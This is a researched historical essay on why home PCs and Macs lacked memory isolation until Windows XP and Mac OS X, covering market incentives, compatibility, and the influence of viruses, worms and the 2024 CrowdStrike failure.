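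One possible explanation is that he tested an unfinished version. His undated account doesn't identify the version. He was responding to a remark that a Microsoft manager made to a trade newspaper in January 1995, and a companion piece by Schulman cites the same newspaper's June 5 issue. O'Reilly (1996), the publisher that hosted his programs, dates an article he wrote on Windows 95 memory protection to April 24, 1995. Microsoft finished Windows 95 on July 14, according to BetaWiki's *Build list legend*. He also addresses readers who are "about to choose their next operating system". So he probably tested a beta, although he mentions the memory requirements on the Windows 95 box, so he may have had the finished product.

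The version probably made little difference for low memory. VirtualDub's *Windows 95/98/ME and large amounts of memory*, a note by a video editor's programmer, reports that all three released systems left their records of running programs completely exposed between 64 kilobytes and 1 megabyte. That range begins where Schulman's blocked area ended. OS/2 Museum's *Book Review* also finds that the account of the system's architecture in Schulman's 1994 book, based on earlier betas, applied to the released product. Microsoft's document may describe the rule programmers were meant to follow, which was to put nothing below 4 megabytes, rather than what the processor enforced.

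Open access to the top region is less certain, because Schulman is the only source for it and Microsoft could have closed some of the region before release. Nobody disputes that the shared region between 2 and 3 gigabytes was open. Five years later, Pietrek wrote that a malicious program could still use it to crash Windows 98.

### Shared memory on the Macintosh

Apple had an even harder problem. The first Macintosh, in 1984, had 128 kilobytes of memory and ran one program at a time, so its designers saw little reason to protect programs from each other. From 1987, Apple's MultiFinder let several programs run at once. Each got a block of shared memory, but nothing stopped it from writing outside that block. A program that mistakenly used a piece of text as a memory address could overwrite another program or the system.

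Macintosh users also loved extensions, small add-ons that changed the system. Programs found each system routine through a table of addresses in memory. An extension replaced an address in the table with the address of its own code, which did something extra and then usually called the original routine. Screen savers worked this way, as did many of Apple's own additions. When two extensions altered the same routine, they could interfere with each other and crash the machine. Isolation would have prevented an ordinary program from changing the system for all the others, so Apple would have had to break the extensions or build an approved way to do each of their jobs.

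A smaller change in 1987 had already shown how much Macintosh programs depended on such details. The original processor used 24 bits of each 32-bit address and ignored the other eight. To save space, Apple's designers stored notes in the spare bits, such as whether a block of memory could move. They supplied a routine for changing these notes, but many programmers changed the bits directly to save time. The Macintosh II, released in 1987, had a processor that used all 32 bits and would have treated the notes as part of the address. To keep old programs working, Apple made the new machine ignore the extra bits too. As a result, it could use only 8 megabytes of memory, although the hardware could hold far more. System 7 brought full 32-bit addressing in 1991, four years later, and still had a switch for going back to 24 bits. Giving every program separate memory was a larger change and was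 likely to take longer.

In *MacOS vs Win95*, Every (1999) fiercely defends the Macintosh, arguing that newer models stopped programs from overwriting each other's code. But even he accepts that one program could still overwrite another's data.

### Putting the old programs in a box

An operating system can keep old programs working without leaving all memory open. It can give them a space where everything looks as it used to, and block them from reaching memory outside it. IBM and Microsoft tried this in 1987 with OS/2.

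The first version of IBM and Microsoft's OS/2 could run only one MS-DOS program at a time. IBM insisted that OS/2 run on the 80286, which could run MS-DOS programs only in unprotected real mode. The program took over the whole screen and stopped running when the user switched to something else. Microsoft's programmers wanted to require the 80386, whose virtual 8086 mode could have run many MS-DOS programs at once. According to *Doing Windows, Part 4*, IBM replied that developers would soon convert their programs to OS/2, which would solve the problem.

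Microsoft's *Do Not Use DOS 3.x Box with OS/2 on LAN Man 2.0* warns that on an 80286, each switch between modes left the computer unable to respond to its devices for almost a millisecond. At 19,200 bits a second, a serial line delivers a character about every half millisecond, and the serial chip in a typical PC of the time could hold only one waiting character. A user who changed windows during a transfer could therefore lose data.

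IBM and Microsoft designed OS/2 for a gradual transition from MS-DOS. It could share files with MS-DOS, and developers could write one program for both systems, according to OS/2 Museum's *OS/2 1.0*. Only 4 percent of people with an 80286 machine, and 16 percent of those with an 80386, adopted OS/2 during November and December 1988. By 1990 it ran on 1 percent of American PCs, compared with 66 percent for MS-DOS, as *Doing Windows, Part 4* reports. The single MS-DOS session was one reason so few people switched, but OS/2 also needed a lot of memory, lacked drivers for many common printers and had few programs of its own.

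OS/2 2.0, released in 1992, required an 80386 processor. It ran many MS-DOS programs at once, each as its own protected process, according to *Multiple Virtual DOS Machines*, a copy of an IBM manual on os2.kr. This solved the technical problem of combining isolation with old software nine years before Windows XP. But by 1992 Windows 3.0 had been on sale for two years, and most developers were writing for it.

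From 1994 to 1996, Apple tried to replace System 7 with Copland, which had a small new kernel with protected memory. Existing programs would all run in one memory space, along with the old drawing routines they depended on. If one program crashed, it could crash the others too, but the kernel would keep running and restart the space automatically.

New programs could run as separate, protected processes, but those processes could not have windows or menus. The old drawing routines could serve only one caller at a time, so they had to stay in the shared space, where protected processes could not use them. Apple suggested that developers put the visible part of a large program in the shared space and have it start protected helpers for the heavy work. A word processor written this way would still have crashed whenever another program there corrupted its visible part.

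Apple cancelled Copland in August 1996, partly because of compatibility but perhaps mainly because groups across the company had added so many unrelated features that nobody could finish it. At a developers' conference that year, the demonstration version couldn't edit text, and it corrupted its disks so often that staff regularly erased them and reinstalled the system. If Apple had been better run, it might well have shipped Copland. Customers would have had a sturdier kernel, but nearly everything they saw on the screen would still have shared memory.

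### How Windows XP and Mac OS X kept old programs running

Windows XP inherited its solution from Windows NT, which had used a similar one since 1993. Pietrek describes the version in Windows 2000, XP's immediate predecessor. Old 16-bit Windows programs ran inside NTVDM, a program that imitated the system they expected. The kernel treated NTVDM as an ordinary 32-bit process with its own page tables, so the programs inside it could change only NTVDM's memory.

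Windows also had to handle MS-DOS programs that controlled hardware directly. Microsoft's *Running Nonnative Applications in Windows 2000 Professional* lists stand-in drivers for the serial ports, printers, video card and timer. When a program sent a character straight to the printer port, the processor stopped it, and the stand-in passed the character to the real Windows driver. The program ran as if it had reached the port itself. If a program tried to control a device that had no stand-in, it failed.

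Windows NT isolated old 16-bit Windows programs from the rest of the system only as a group. By default, they shared one NTVDM (NT Virtual DOS Machine) and could still freeze each other. Platinum Technology's *Make Stability the Default for Win16 Apps Under NT 4.0* (1998) criticizes this default. Users could run each program in its own memory, but programs that exchanged data through shared memory could then no longer do so.

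Some 32-bit programs accidentally relied on quirks of how Windows 95 handed out memory. Microsoft recompiled the original Windows 95 code for handing out memory and included it in later versions of Windows. Microsoft could turn it on for one program at a time, so that the program's old mistakes were as harmless as they had been in 1995, without weakening the isolation of anything else.

Apple bought NeXT at the end of 1996 and built its new system on NeXT's Unix-based software. At first it asked developers to rewrite their programs for NeXT's routines, while existing programs would run in a separate compatibility environment. Large developers such as Adobe and Microsoft resisted rewriting programs they had spent years writing. In 1998 Apple offered them an easier way to adapt their programs, and Mac OS X shipped with two ways to run Macintosh software.

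The Classic environment ran a complete copy of Mac OS 9 as a single process. Old programs and many extensions worked inside it much as before. They could still crash each other, but not the rest of the machine. Carbon was for programs that developers were willing to revise. It kept most of the old system's routines and dropped those that made no sense when each program had separate memory. Many of the old routines for managing memory remained, but they now called the modern system underneath. Once a developer removed calls to the dropped routines and recompiled the program, it ran as a protected process with windows and menus. Copland had never offered protected programs windows and menus, so developers had little reason to convert anything users could see.

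Even so, the move took years. Apple did not make Mac OS X the startup system on new Macs until January 2002, about ten months after its release. Adobe's Photoshop moved to Carbon in 2002, and QuarkXPress, which many publishers depended on, followed in 2003. Apple dropped Classic in 2007.

### What had changed by 2001

Walled-off spaces for old programs had existed for years by 2001. Apple had sold one since 1990, when its Unix system, A/UX, began to run ordinary Macintosh programs. Several other things had to change before such a space was good enough for home users.

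By 2001, memory was cheap enough for a PC or Macintosh to hold both the new system and an imitation of the old one. Microsoft had also built approved ways to do much of what programs used to do by bypassing the operating system. A 32-bit program could share data through a mapped file, and utilities had official ways to load their code into other programs. Games could use DirectX, a set of routines introduced in 1995 that gave them quick access to graphics and sound through drivers. DirectX took the longest to reach the systems that isolated programs. Windows NT 4.0 supported only early versions, so many games of the late 1990s ran on Windows 98 but not on NT. Windows 2000 included a current version.

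Perhaps the largest change was in the programs people owned. In 1995 most of them were 16-bit. Windows 95 gave developers a mass market for 32-bit programs, which kept their data in private memory and used largely the same system routines as programs for NT. By the time XP came out, developers had spent six years writing programs that could run in isolation, though mostly for a system that isolated them poorly. XP could run such programs without a separate compatibility environment. Windows 95 delayed isolation by giving households a reason to stay off NT, but it also did much to ease the later switch.

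Old software therefore almost completely prevented isolation on the 80286, where an isolated system could run only one MS-DOS program at a time. With OS/2 2.0 and Windows NT, isolation took extra memory and stopped some games and devices from working, but these problems shrank every year as people replaced their programs. Microsoft could have asked home users to accept them in 1997 or 1998, when new PCs had enough memory for NT. Home users' computers would have crashed less, though some users would have lost games they cared about.

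## Why sellers and buyers did not pay for isolation

By about 1997, new home PCs could run Windows NT, and most new programs other than games worked on it. But Microsoft kept selling home users a system that isolated programs poorly. The usual economic explanation is that nobody had much to gain from a change. Developers wanted the largest market, buyers wanted the most programs and could not easily judge safety, and companies whose faulty programs caused crashes did not pay for the damage. A rival explanation is that crashes did little harm to home users, so buyers were right not to pay to prevent them.

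### Developers and buyers followed each other

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad engineering. Developers write programs for the operating system with the most users, and those programs attract still more users. Developers also want a large market because the first copy of a program may cost millions to produce and later copies almost nothing. Once customers have bought programs and learned to use them, switching to another system is expensive. As a result, one firm tends to dominate the market. A company that spends an extra year making its system safe may therefore lose to one that ships early and fixes problems later, and Anderson considers shipping early perfectly rational.

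In NT's first year, Microsoft shipped about 500,000 copies of it and about 25 million copies of ordinary Windows, according to estimates in a July 1994 editorial in Microprocessor Report, a chip-industry newsletter. If a developer sold a $50 program to 1 percent of each system's new users, the Windows version would bring in $12.5 million and the NT version $250,000, which might not cover the programmers' salaries.

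The editorial describes the resulting cycle for NT on computers with non-Intel processors. Few people bought these machines, so few developers converted programs for them, and the shortage of programs gave people little reason to buy one. Two manufacturers, Digital and MIPS, offered developers help and sometimes cash to convert their programs. By then, Digital had about 500 programs on sale for its machines, and MIPS had 70. NT was better off on ordinary PCs because it could run many existing Windows programs there.

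*Doing Windows, Part 10* quotes Schulman, whose tests later showed how exposed Windows 95's memory was, telling developers in 1994 that what matters is "not technical excellence but market penetration". He thought a radically new system had to be at least ten times better than the old one to displace it, and that 25 or 33 percent better was not enough. He also saw a benefit in everyone using the same system, so he did not think the market's choice was merely foolish. Schulman knew the weaknesses of Windows 95 better than almost anyone outside Microsoft and still recommended writing for it, so better-informed developers would probably have made the same choice.

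Anderson adds that the maker of an operating system has to please developers even more than users, but strict security makes programs harder to write. He uses this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had so little security, and why most programs on NT ran with an administrator's full powers. The argument fits privilege separation better than protected memory, because most 32-bit programs written for Windows 95 needed little change to run on NT.

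This overlap also weakened the link between buyers and developers for NT after 1995. In July of that year, Microprocessor Report predicted that the overlap would quickly give NT a large stock of programs. The link therefore explains OS/2's failure and NT's slow start better than it explains why homes still lacked NT in 1999.

Games and add-on devices remained a problem for longer. A company that made scanners or sound cards had to write a driver for each system, and started with the one most of its customers used. According to Microsoft's *Demand for Windows NT Workstation Surges Past 15 Million Units* (1998), NT had drivers for about 6,574 devices by June 1998, 63 percent more than when version 4.0 came out in July 1996, so version 4.0 must have started with about 4,000.

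### How many people chose Windows 95 over NT?

*Doing Windows, Part 10* puts the user base of Windows 95 over the 1990s at about 50 times that of NT, which cannot be right for the whole decade. Microsoft had sold over 15 million licences for NT Workstation, the desktop version, by June 1998, and 50 times that is 750 million. Only about 89 million copies of all desktop operating systems shipped in 1998, according to Miles and Wilcox (1999), *Windows 95 remains most popular operating system*. A ratio of 50 to 1 does match the 1994 shipment estimates, but these compare NT with the Windows versions that came before Windows 95.

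The table combines those estimates with 1996 shares from a Tech Insider chronology and 1998 shares from Miles and Wilcox. "Home-line Windows" means Windows 3.x, 95 and 98, although offices used these too.

| Period | Measure | Home-line Windows | Windows NT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1993 to mid-1994 | Copies shipped | 25 million | 0.5 million | 50 to 1 |
| May 1996 | Share of operating systems | 74% | 1% | roughly 74 to 1 |
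| 1998 | Share of desktop systems shipped | 76% | 11% | 7 to 1 |

The 1996 ratio is very rough, because a share rounded to 1 percent could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The fall to 7 to 1 by 1998 is too large to be a rounding error. It happened while memory prices collapsed and NT gained programs and drivers, so cost and compatibility had been holding back some buyers.

Most of the new NT users were in companies. Microsoft's *Windows NT Workstation Licenses Exceed 11 Million* (1997) lists large insurers such as Allstate and Prudential among customers that had made NT their standard. These figures don't separate homes from offices, and the ratio among homes alone may well have stayed above 50 to 1.

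Sales figures are also poor evidence of what home users preferred, because most of them never made a choice. Zisman (1996) reports in *Whether you prefer Win95 or Windows NT, Microsoft has carved out another huge market* that nearly 10 million new computers came with Windows 95 in 1995, while about 4 million people bought it as an upgrade, so about 70 percent of its first users got it with a computer. Miles and Wilcox found that in 1999 few large manufacturers would let an individual customer order even Windows 95 instead of Windows 98. Corporate customers could choose, and most of Dell's took Windows 95 or NT, with the majority preferring 95.

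That majority is evidence against blaming the delay on ignorant consumers. Professional buyers had technical staff and a choice of systems, yet most still bought the less protected one. Their suppliers told Miles and Wilcox that these buyers wanted to avoid the trouble of switching and were waiting for Windows 2000.

### Could buyers tell which system was safer?

A second economic argument is that buyers don't pay for quality they can't see. Akerlof (1970) made this argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Anderson's numerical version has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which.

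1. A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be good or bad will pay the average, $2,000.
2. Owners of good cars won't sell for $2,000, so they withdraw them.
3. Buyers notice that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000.

In a "market for lemons", buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so nobody sells a good car, even though some buyers would pay $3,000 for one if they could be sure of getting it. Anderson thinks the same process drives good security products out of the market. Anderson and Moore later wrote, more cautiously, that many software markets have aspects of a market for lemons.

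The argument works well for individual programs. Someone comparing two word processors in a shop couldn't see which one occasionally wrote to the wrong memory address. Using them at home didn't settle which one was at fault either, because a stray write could crash a different program an hour later. A developer who spent six months removing such bugs would have found it hard to charge more for the program.

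It works less well for the choice between Windows 95 and NT. Microsoft sold both and told customers that NT was safer. Its *Questions and Answers About Windows 95*, a chapter of a guide for reviewers, recommended NT to customers who needed "the highest level of protection" for their data and programs. A month before Windows 95 went on sale, the trade publication *Microprocessor Report* called it "relatively easy to crash".

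But Microsoft also blurred the difference. The same chapter says that Windows 95 "provides the highest level of protection" for new 32-bit programs, the same phrase it uses for NT. Another chapter, *An Overview of Windows 95*, says that because 32-bit programs had separate memory, a faulty one couldn't affect anything else that was running. Schulman's tests showed that it could. A customer who read the whole guide carefully would have learned that NT had more protection, but not how much memory Windows 95 left unprotected.

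Akerlof also discusses remedies, such as guarantees and brand names. A guarantee makes the seller pay if the product turns out to be bad, so buyers can trust the product without inspecting it. Software companies offered very few such guarantees.

### Who paid for a crash?

Licences for mass-market software typically limited an unhappy customer to a refund or a replacement disk and excluded compensation for lost work. If the letter-writing program from the earlier example destroyed a year of accounts, its maker owed the user at most the price of the program. The complaint might even have gone to the maker of the accounts program, because that program appeared to fail.

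Anderson's best evidence that this matters comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, an American bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The comparison suggests that the party able to prevent a loss will do so more reliably if it also has to pay for it. But the banks also differed in other ways, and nobody made the same comparison among software companies.

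Isolation would have helped with this problem even without a change in the law. When the processor stops a forbidden write, the system can identify the program responsible. The user then knows whom to complain to, and the developer has a reason to fix the bug. With shared memory, users couldn't see which program was at fault, so careless developers were shielded from complaints.

Other companies' bugs did hurt Microsoft's reputation, because users blamed Windows. In *Robustness*, the reviewer's guide chapter on crashes, Microsoft concedes that some users thought Windows 3.0 unstable, and attributes most of the trouble to programs that passed bad data to the system. So the company had a reason to contain faulty programs, although the harm to its reputation was probably much smaller than the harm to its customers. Anderson cites an estimate by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko that the support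 costs Microsoft left to users greatly exceeded the company's revenue. The estimate includes time people spent waiting for their PCs to start and shut down, so isolation would have removed only part of those costs.

Companies could notice these costs more easily than households, which never got a bill for an evening lost to a crash. Companies employed people to fix broken PCs and could count the hours. Microsoft's *The Business Case for Windows NT Workstation 4.0 Today* promised them savings of up to $3,514 per user per year, citing the research firm Gartner. The figure comes from a sales document and applies to companies that managed their PCs centrally, but it shows what Microsoft thought would persuade them. By 1998, the PC manufacturer Micron was installing NT on more than half of its desktop PCs because customers kept asking for security and reliability.

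### Were home users right not to pay?

People don't buy security, the Microsoft computer scientist Butler Lampson wrote in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2000), "because the danger is small, and because security is a pain." A secure system takes longer to build, so it lacks the latest features, and it makes more work for its users. Lampson took sales of security products as a sign that insecurity wasn't hurting people much. They complained about it but would not spend much money or give up many features to reduce it.

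Lampson was writing about attacks, whereas most home users in 1995 had more to fear from bugs, but his rule for how much protection to buy applies to both. Protection should cost less than the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by how often the loss is likely to happen.

As a rough estimate, NT would have had to prevent about 24 crashes a year, or one every two weeks, to be worth buying for a household in 1995. It needed about $240 of extra memory. Microsoft also charged $249 more for NT in 1994, and if that difference still held a year later, the total was $489, or about $122 a year on a computer kept for four years. The estimate assumes that a crash wasted half an hour of work and that the user valued an hour at $10, which makes each crash a $5 loss. NT clearly wasn't worth buying for someone who wrote a few letters and played games that it couldn't run, but it could easily have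 been for someone running a business from home, who might lose far more than $5 in a crash.

By 2000, 64 megabytes of memory cost only about $50. Avoiding two or three crashes a year for four years is worth that much. Lampson's argument is therefore much stronger for 1995 than for 2000, unless the price of NT or the loss of old games deterred buyers. The price of NT was Microsoft's decision, since another copy cost almost nothing to make.

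Lampson's evidence from sales has a weakness too. Purchases show how much people value safety only if they know what they are buying and have an alternative, and most home buyers had neither that knowledge nor an alternative. Lampson later moved closer to Anderson on the first point. In a 2004 revision of the paper, he called the harm from attacks "limited, though growing". By 2009 he was arguing that nobody knew the costs of having security or of lacking it. Lampson (2009) still thought it was rational for users to ignore security, but a rational person who doesn't know what a loss would cost can still buy too little protection.

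His point about inconvenience holds up better. He noted in 2004 that the only really successful security products were firewalls and antivirus programs, which needed no setup by users and rarely interrupted them. Protected memory is similar, since users don't have to configure it. Limits on what a program may do with a user's files are much harder to hide from users, which may help explain why they reached homes later.

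### What Microsoft's advertising reveals

Home users plainly cared about crashes, or Microsoft would have had no reason to advertise Windows 95 as robust. It gave robustness a whole chapter of the reviewer's guide. In a buyer's guide in Quirk's, a magazine for market researchers, the first question for people considering Windows 95 was whether their system had crashed while running a large program.

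Sellers and buyers seem to have cared more about other things. In a guide for reviewers, Microsoft said that customers most wanted the PC to be easier to work with. One list of new features in the guide's overview puts "increased robustness" eighth out of nine, after fax and internet access. The guide's readers were mainly journalists and corporate customers, so the order is only indirect evidence of what home users wanted.

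Windows 95 improved on Windows 3.x in ways that buyers could notice. It checked more of the data that programs passed to it, and it could more reliably close a stuck program without restarting the computer. GCN's *What's really behind the Windows 95 curtain?* (1995) found in laboratory tests that programs failed less often than on Windows 3.x and that recovery was usually much easier. According to Microsoft's *One-Year Anniversary of Windows 95 to Be Celebrated* (1996), nine out of ten customers were satisfied and would buy it again.

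Microsoft chose weaker protection when stronger protection had drawbacks. For example, it left the strongest memory protection for MS-DOS programs off by default because checking each access took time. One of its product managers told a trade newspaper in January 1995 that he did not think the details of the system's design mattered to most customers. He was probably right about the details themselves, but customers did notice how often their computers crashed. They compared them with the Windows 3.1 machines they had used before and were pleased. Few of them had used NT at home and knew how much less often a computer could crash.

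This explains why Microsoft could sell Windows 95 in 1995. By 1998 it may have mattered more that dissatisfied customers had no good alternative. Windows NT, OS/2, Linux and other versions of Unix together made up about 14 percent of the desktop systems shipped that year, according to Miles and Wilcox, and NT alone accounted for three-quarters of that. The Macintosh, the obvious alternative for a household, didn't isolate programs either. A rival with protected memory and a good supply of games might have forced Microsoft to bring NT to homes sooner, but the link between buyers and developers made such a rival very unlikely.

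Microsoft may also have earned more by keeping its home line separate from NT. In 1995 NT's list price was four times that of Windows 95. Anderson describes how companies make their cheap products worse so that customers who can afford the expensive one will buy it. He cites a French economist's 1849 account of railways that left third-class carriages without roofs to frighten richer passengers into second class. He does not apply this to NT, and the evidence for doing so is thin. Windows 95 was a separate system rather than NT with its protection removed, and Microsoft twice planned to replace the home line with NT. But NT's higher price gave the company a reason not to hurry that replacement.

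Microsoft did not lose sales by waiting, either. Computerworld, citing figures from the research firm IDC, reported that shipments of the Windows 95 family, including Windows Me, rose by another 8 percent in 2000. Microsoft replaced the family with Windows XP the following year.

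## What crashes, viruses and worms changed

Buyers did not push Microsoft into isolating programs on home computers, and the dates suggest that viruses and worms didn't either. Windows XP, with its protected memory, was nearly finished when the first of the big Windows worms struck. The familiar account, in which viruses and worms embarrassed the company into making Windows safer, does fit the dates for the firewall that XP users got in 2004.

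A virus spreads when people open infected files, while a worm spreads across a network by itself.

| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Everyday crashes | Windows 95 contained faults better than Windows 3.1, but still shared memory |
| March 1999 | Melissa, an email virus | Little in Windows itself |
| April 1999 | Chernobyl virus erases disks | Nothing in the design of home Windows |
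| May 2000 | ILOVEYOU, an email virus | Outlook blocked risky attachments from June |
| July and September 2001 | Code Red and Nimda worms | Microsoft began making its web server safer by default |
| October 2001 | Windows XP goes on sale | Homes got protected memory, with the firewall off |
| January 2002 | Gates's Trustworthy Computing memo | Security training and code reviews |
| September 2002 | Windows XP Service Pack 1 | Firewall still off |
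| January and August 2003 | Slammer and Blaster worms | Work on Service Pack 2 |
| August 2004 | Windows XP Service Pack 2 | Firewall on by default, weaker powers for a key service |
| July 2024 | CrowdStrike failure | A way to run security products outside the kernel, from November 2026 |

### Windows XP came too early for the worms to explain it

The worms may have helped to sell Windows XP, but they can't have caused its design. Microsoft finished XP in August 2001, five weeks after Code Red, and by then its programmers had been building a home system on NT for well over a year. Microsoft had hoped to move home users to NT even earlier, with Windows 2000.

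The Chernobyl virus came early enough to affect the move to protected memory, which would have stopped it. When someone opened an infected program on Windows 95 or 98, the virus changed an entry in the table of interrupt-handling routines, which Schulman had found any program could change. The next matching interrupt ran the virus's code in kernel mode. On April 26, 1999, the anniversary of the Chernobyl reactor accident, the virus overwrote the start of the hard disk and tried to erase the chip that held the computer's startup instructions. On Windows NT, the processor blocked the write to the table, so the virus could not take over.

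Press reports put the damage at hundreds of thousands of computers, many of them in Asia. NT had been on sale for almost six years by then, yet in September 2000 Microsoft released Windows Me, which still had the old shared memory. Victims could blame the Taiwanese student who wrote the virus, or whoever passed on the infected file, and had little reason to think about how Windows managed memory.

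Everyday crashes probably did more than any single disaster to make protected memory worth having. In his 2002 memo, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, mentioned users who wouldn't install a new program because they feared it would destabilize their computers. But people had complained about crashes for a decade without hurrying Microsoft much.

### Email viruses used the owner's authority

Melissa arrived as a Word document. When someone opened it, a small program inside sent copies to the first 50 addresses in the user's Outlook address book. ILOVEYOU, a script attached to an email, mailed itself to every address in the book and overwrote pictures and other files.

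Protected memory does nothing against either virus. Like the thieving letter writer in the earlier example, both made only requests that their user had the authority to make.

Companies noticed ILOVEYOU because many had to shut down their mail servers. Estimates of its cost ran to $10 billion or more, but such figures typically came from multiplying a guess at the number of infected computers by assumed hours of lost work, so they are useful for little more than ranking outbreaks.

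About a month later, Microsoft released its Outlook update, which blocked the riskiest kinds of attachment and warned users when a program tried to read the address book. Gates later cited it as an example of choosing security over features. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted his memo and mocked the example, complaining that a simple change had taken "years of grinding public humiliation".

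### Code Red, Nimda and the Gates memo

Code Red attacked computers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, for which a fix had been available for a month. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that the worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on July 19, 2001. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, counted over 2,000 new victims a minute at the worm's peak. Nimda followed in September and spread through email and shared folders as well as web servers.

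Moore and colleagues also give a cost of more than $2.6 billion for Code Red and its later strains. Divided among the 359,000 machines, that would be about $7,200 each, far more than most of them were worth. The later strains infected more machines and some of the cost was lost business, but the total is less reliable than the infection count, which comes from observed network traffic.

In the autumn Microsoft started a program to make its web server secure by default. In a memo on January 15, 2002, Gates told all employees that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year and thought it had a better chance of succeeding because it came from the top of the company. Microsoft planned to have 7,000 programmers stop development work that February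 for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*.

The worms clearly contributed. Gates cited the "highly publicized computer viruses" of 2001, along with the September 11 attacks, and Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names Code Red, Nimda and ILOVEYOU as the background to the memo. Gates also had a commercial motive, because he wanted businesses to build on .NET, Microsoft's new software for web services, and warned that people would not use it unless they trusted it. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls another influence, a two-hour meeting in December 2001 at which he explained security flaws to Gates and gave him a book on writing secure code.

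Customers had already been asking for this for years. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC who was surprised that Microsoft was "only now" hearing them.

The memo changed how Microsoft wrote software before it changed what home users got. Gates wanted products to be secure "right out of the box". Windows XP already included a firewall, a filter that drops unrequested incoming messages, but Microsoft shipped it switched off. Microsoft also left it off in Service Pack 1, a large free update released eight months after the memo.

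### How Blaster got past protected memory

In January 2003 the Slammer worm hit about 75,000 machines running Microsoft's database software, most of them within ten minutes. Blaster, in August, was a much bigger problem for ordinary users. Errata Security (2013) slightly overstates its reach in calling it the first worm to threaten all Windows desktops with no extra software installed. According to eWeek's *Blaster Worm on the Move*, the flaw was in every current version except Windows Me, so the home system with the weakest isolation was not vulnerable.

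Blaster attacked RPC, a Windows service that handles requests from other computers:

1. An infected computer sent a request to the RPC service on another machine. The request contained a name too long for the space the service had set aside.
2. The service copied the name without checking its length, and the extra bytes ran over into neighbouring memory.
3. Those bytes replaced a record of where the service should continue its work, so the processor jumped to instructions hidden in the request.
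4. The instructions opened a connection through which the attacking computer told its victim to download and run the worm.

Every write in step 2 landed in the service's own memory, so the page tables allowed it. But the worm now controlled the RPC service, which ran as Local System, an account with at least as much power over the machine as an administrator. The worm gained that power without touching the kernel's memory.

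The user didn't have to open anything, and restricting the owner's account would not have helped either, because the service ran under its own account no matter who was logged in. Blocking the request before it reached the service would have helped, and so would giving the service less authority.

### How many computers did Blaster infect?

Estimates of how many computers MSBlast infected differ by a factor of roughly 100. A monitor on a large block of unused internet addresses recorded about 106,000 infected addresses in a day. Microsoft's removal tool cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004. CRN's *Happy Anniversary MSBlast* gives Microsoft's count as nearly 10 million, and Errata Security puts it at well over 10 million.

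The estimates in the millions are more believable, because a whole office can share one internet address and the monitor received nothing from most networks. Errata Security also reports more than 100,000 infections in the US Department of Defense alone. But Microsoft's tool counted computers infected months after the first outbreak, so its total doesn't measure how many were infected at once.

In a survey, 19 research universities spent an average of $299,579 each over five weeks recovering from the Blaster worm and its variants, or about $5.7 million in total. ACM Queue describes a software team whose customers' shop payment systems began failing one after another. More than 100 of them failed within four hours, before anyone realized a worm was responsible.

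After the Blaster worm, Microsoft changed Windows' default settings rather than blame customers for not installing the fix it had released 26 days before the worm appeared.

### What Service Pack 2 changed

Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP in August 2004, a year after Blaster. Andersen and Abella (2004), in *Changes to Functionality in Windows XP Service Pack 2*, name Blaster and an email virus, SoBig.F, as examples of what the update should stop. The update tightened the rules for attachments and web pages. On processors that supported it, Windows could also mark memory as data only, so that the processor would not run instructions an attacker had put there.

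The firewall was now on by default. Previously, users had to turn it on by running a wizard or finding the right setting, which Andersen and Abella (2004, Part 2) wrote "proved too difficult for many users". They thought that if the firewall had been on by default in 2003, Blaster would have had much less impact, even on computers without the fix.

Microsoft also split the RPC service in two. A small new service did the work that needed Local System's authority, and the rest ran under a weaker account, so an attacker who took over that larger part would no longer control the whole machine. Users didn't have to do anything to get this privilege separation. Microsoft didn't limit users' own accounts until Windows Vista.

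These changes broke some programs, particularly ones that waited for incoming connections. Microsoft published an *Application Compatibility Testing and Mitigation Guide for Windows XP Service Pack 2* to help companies find the affected programs. In the 1990s, Microsoft had usually chosen to keep old programs working when faced with such conflicts.

The update seems to have worked. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reported that 79 percent of Blaster removals were on computers running the original Windows XP, 21 percent on Service Pack 1 and almost none on Service Pack 2. But Service Pack 2 also included the fix for the flaw that Blaster exploited, so the figures don't show how much of the difference was due to the firewall.

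Microsoft had also become faster at cleaning up. In eWeek's *Sasser*, a Microsoft manager said recovery took 38 days after Blaster and five after Sasser, a similar worm of spring 2004. Service Pack 2 wasn't out yet, so the firewall default can't explain the faster recovery. The default didn't end network worms either, as Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, many of them without current fixes.

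### The CrowdStrike failure of 2024

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 percent of the total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The cause was an ordinary bug, not an attack. Bugs of the same kind had crashed home computers in 1995, but this one was in the kernel.

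CrowdStrike's product included drivers, software that runs in kernel mode. After the update, one of them tried to read from an address with no valid page behind it. The processor caught the error, as it would in any program. But Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* explains that kernel code can't fail and restart like an ordinary program, so Windows had to stop. Many machines crashed again each time they started, and staff had to repair them by hand.

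Security companies had reasons to run their software in the kernel. A driver there can watch the whole system, block a suspicious file before it opens, and start early enough to catch malicious software that loads before ordinary programs. It can also process heavy network traffic faster, and it is harder to switch off, even for an attacker with administrator privileges. CrowdStrike was one of many companies doing this. *Bob and Alice in Kernel Land Part 2* links at least 1,608 of 2,069 listed Windows drivers to security products.

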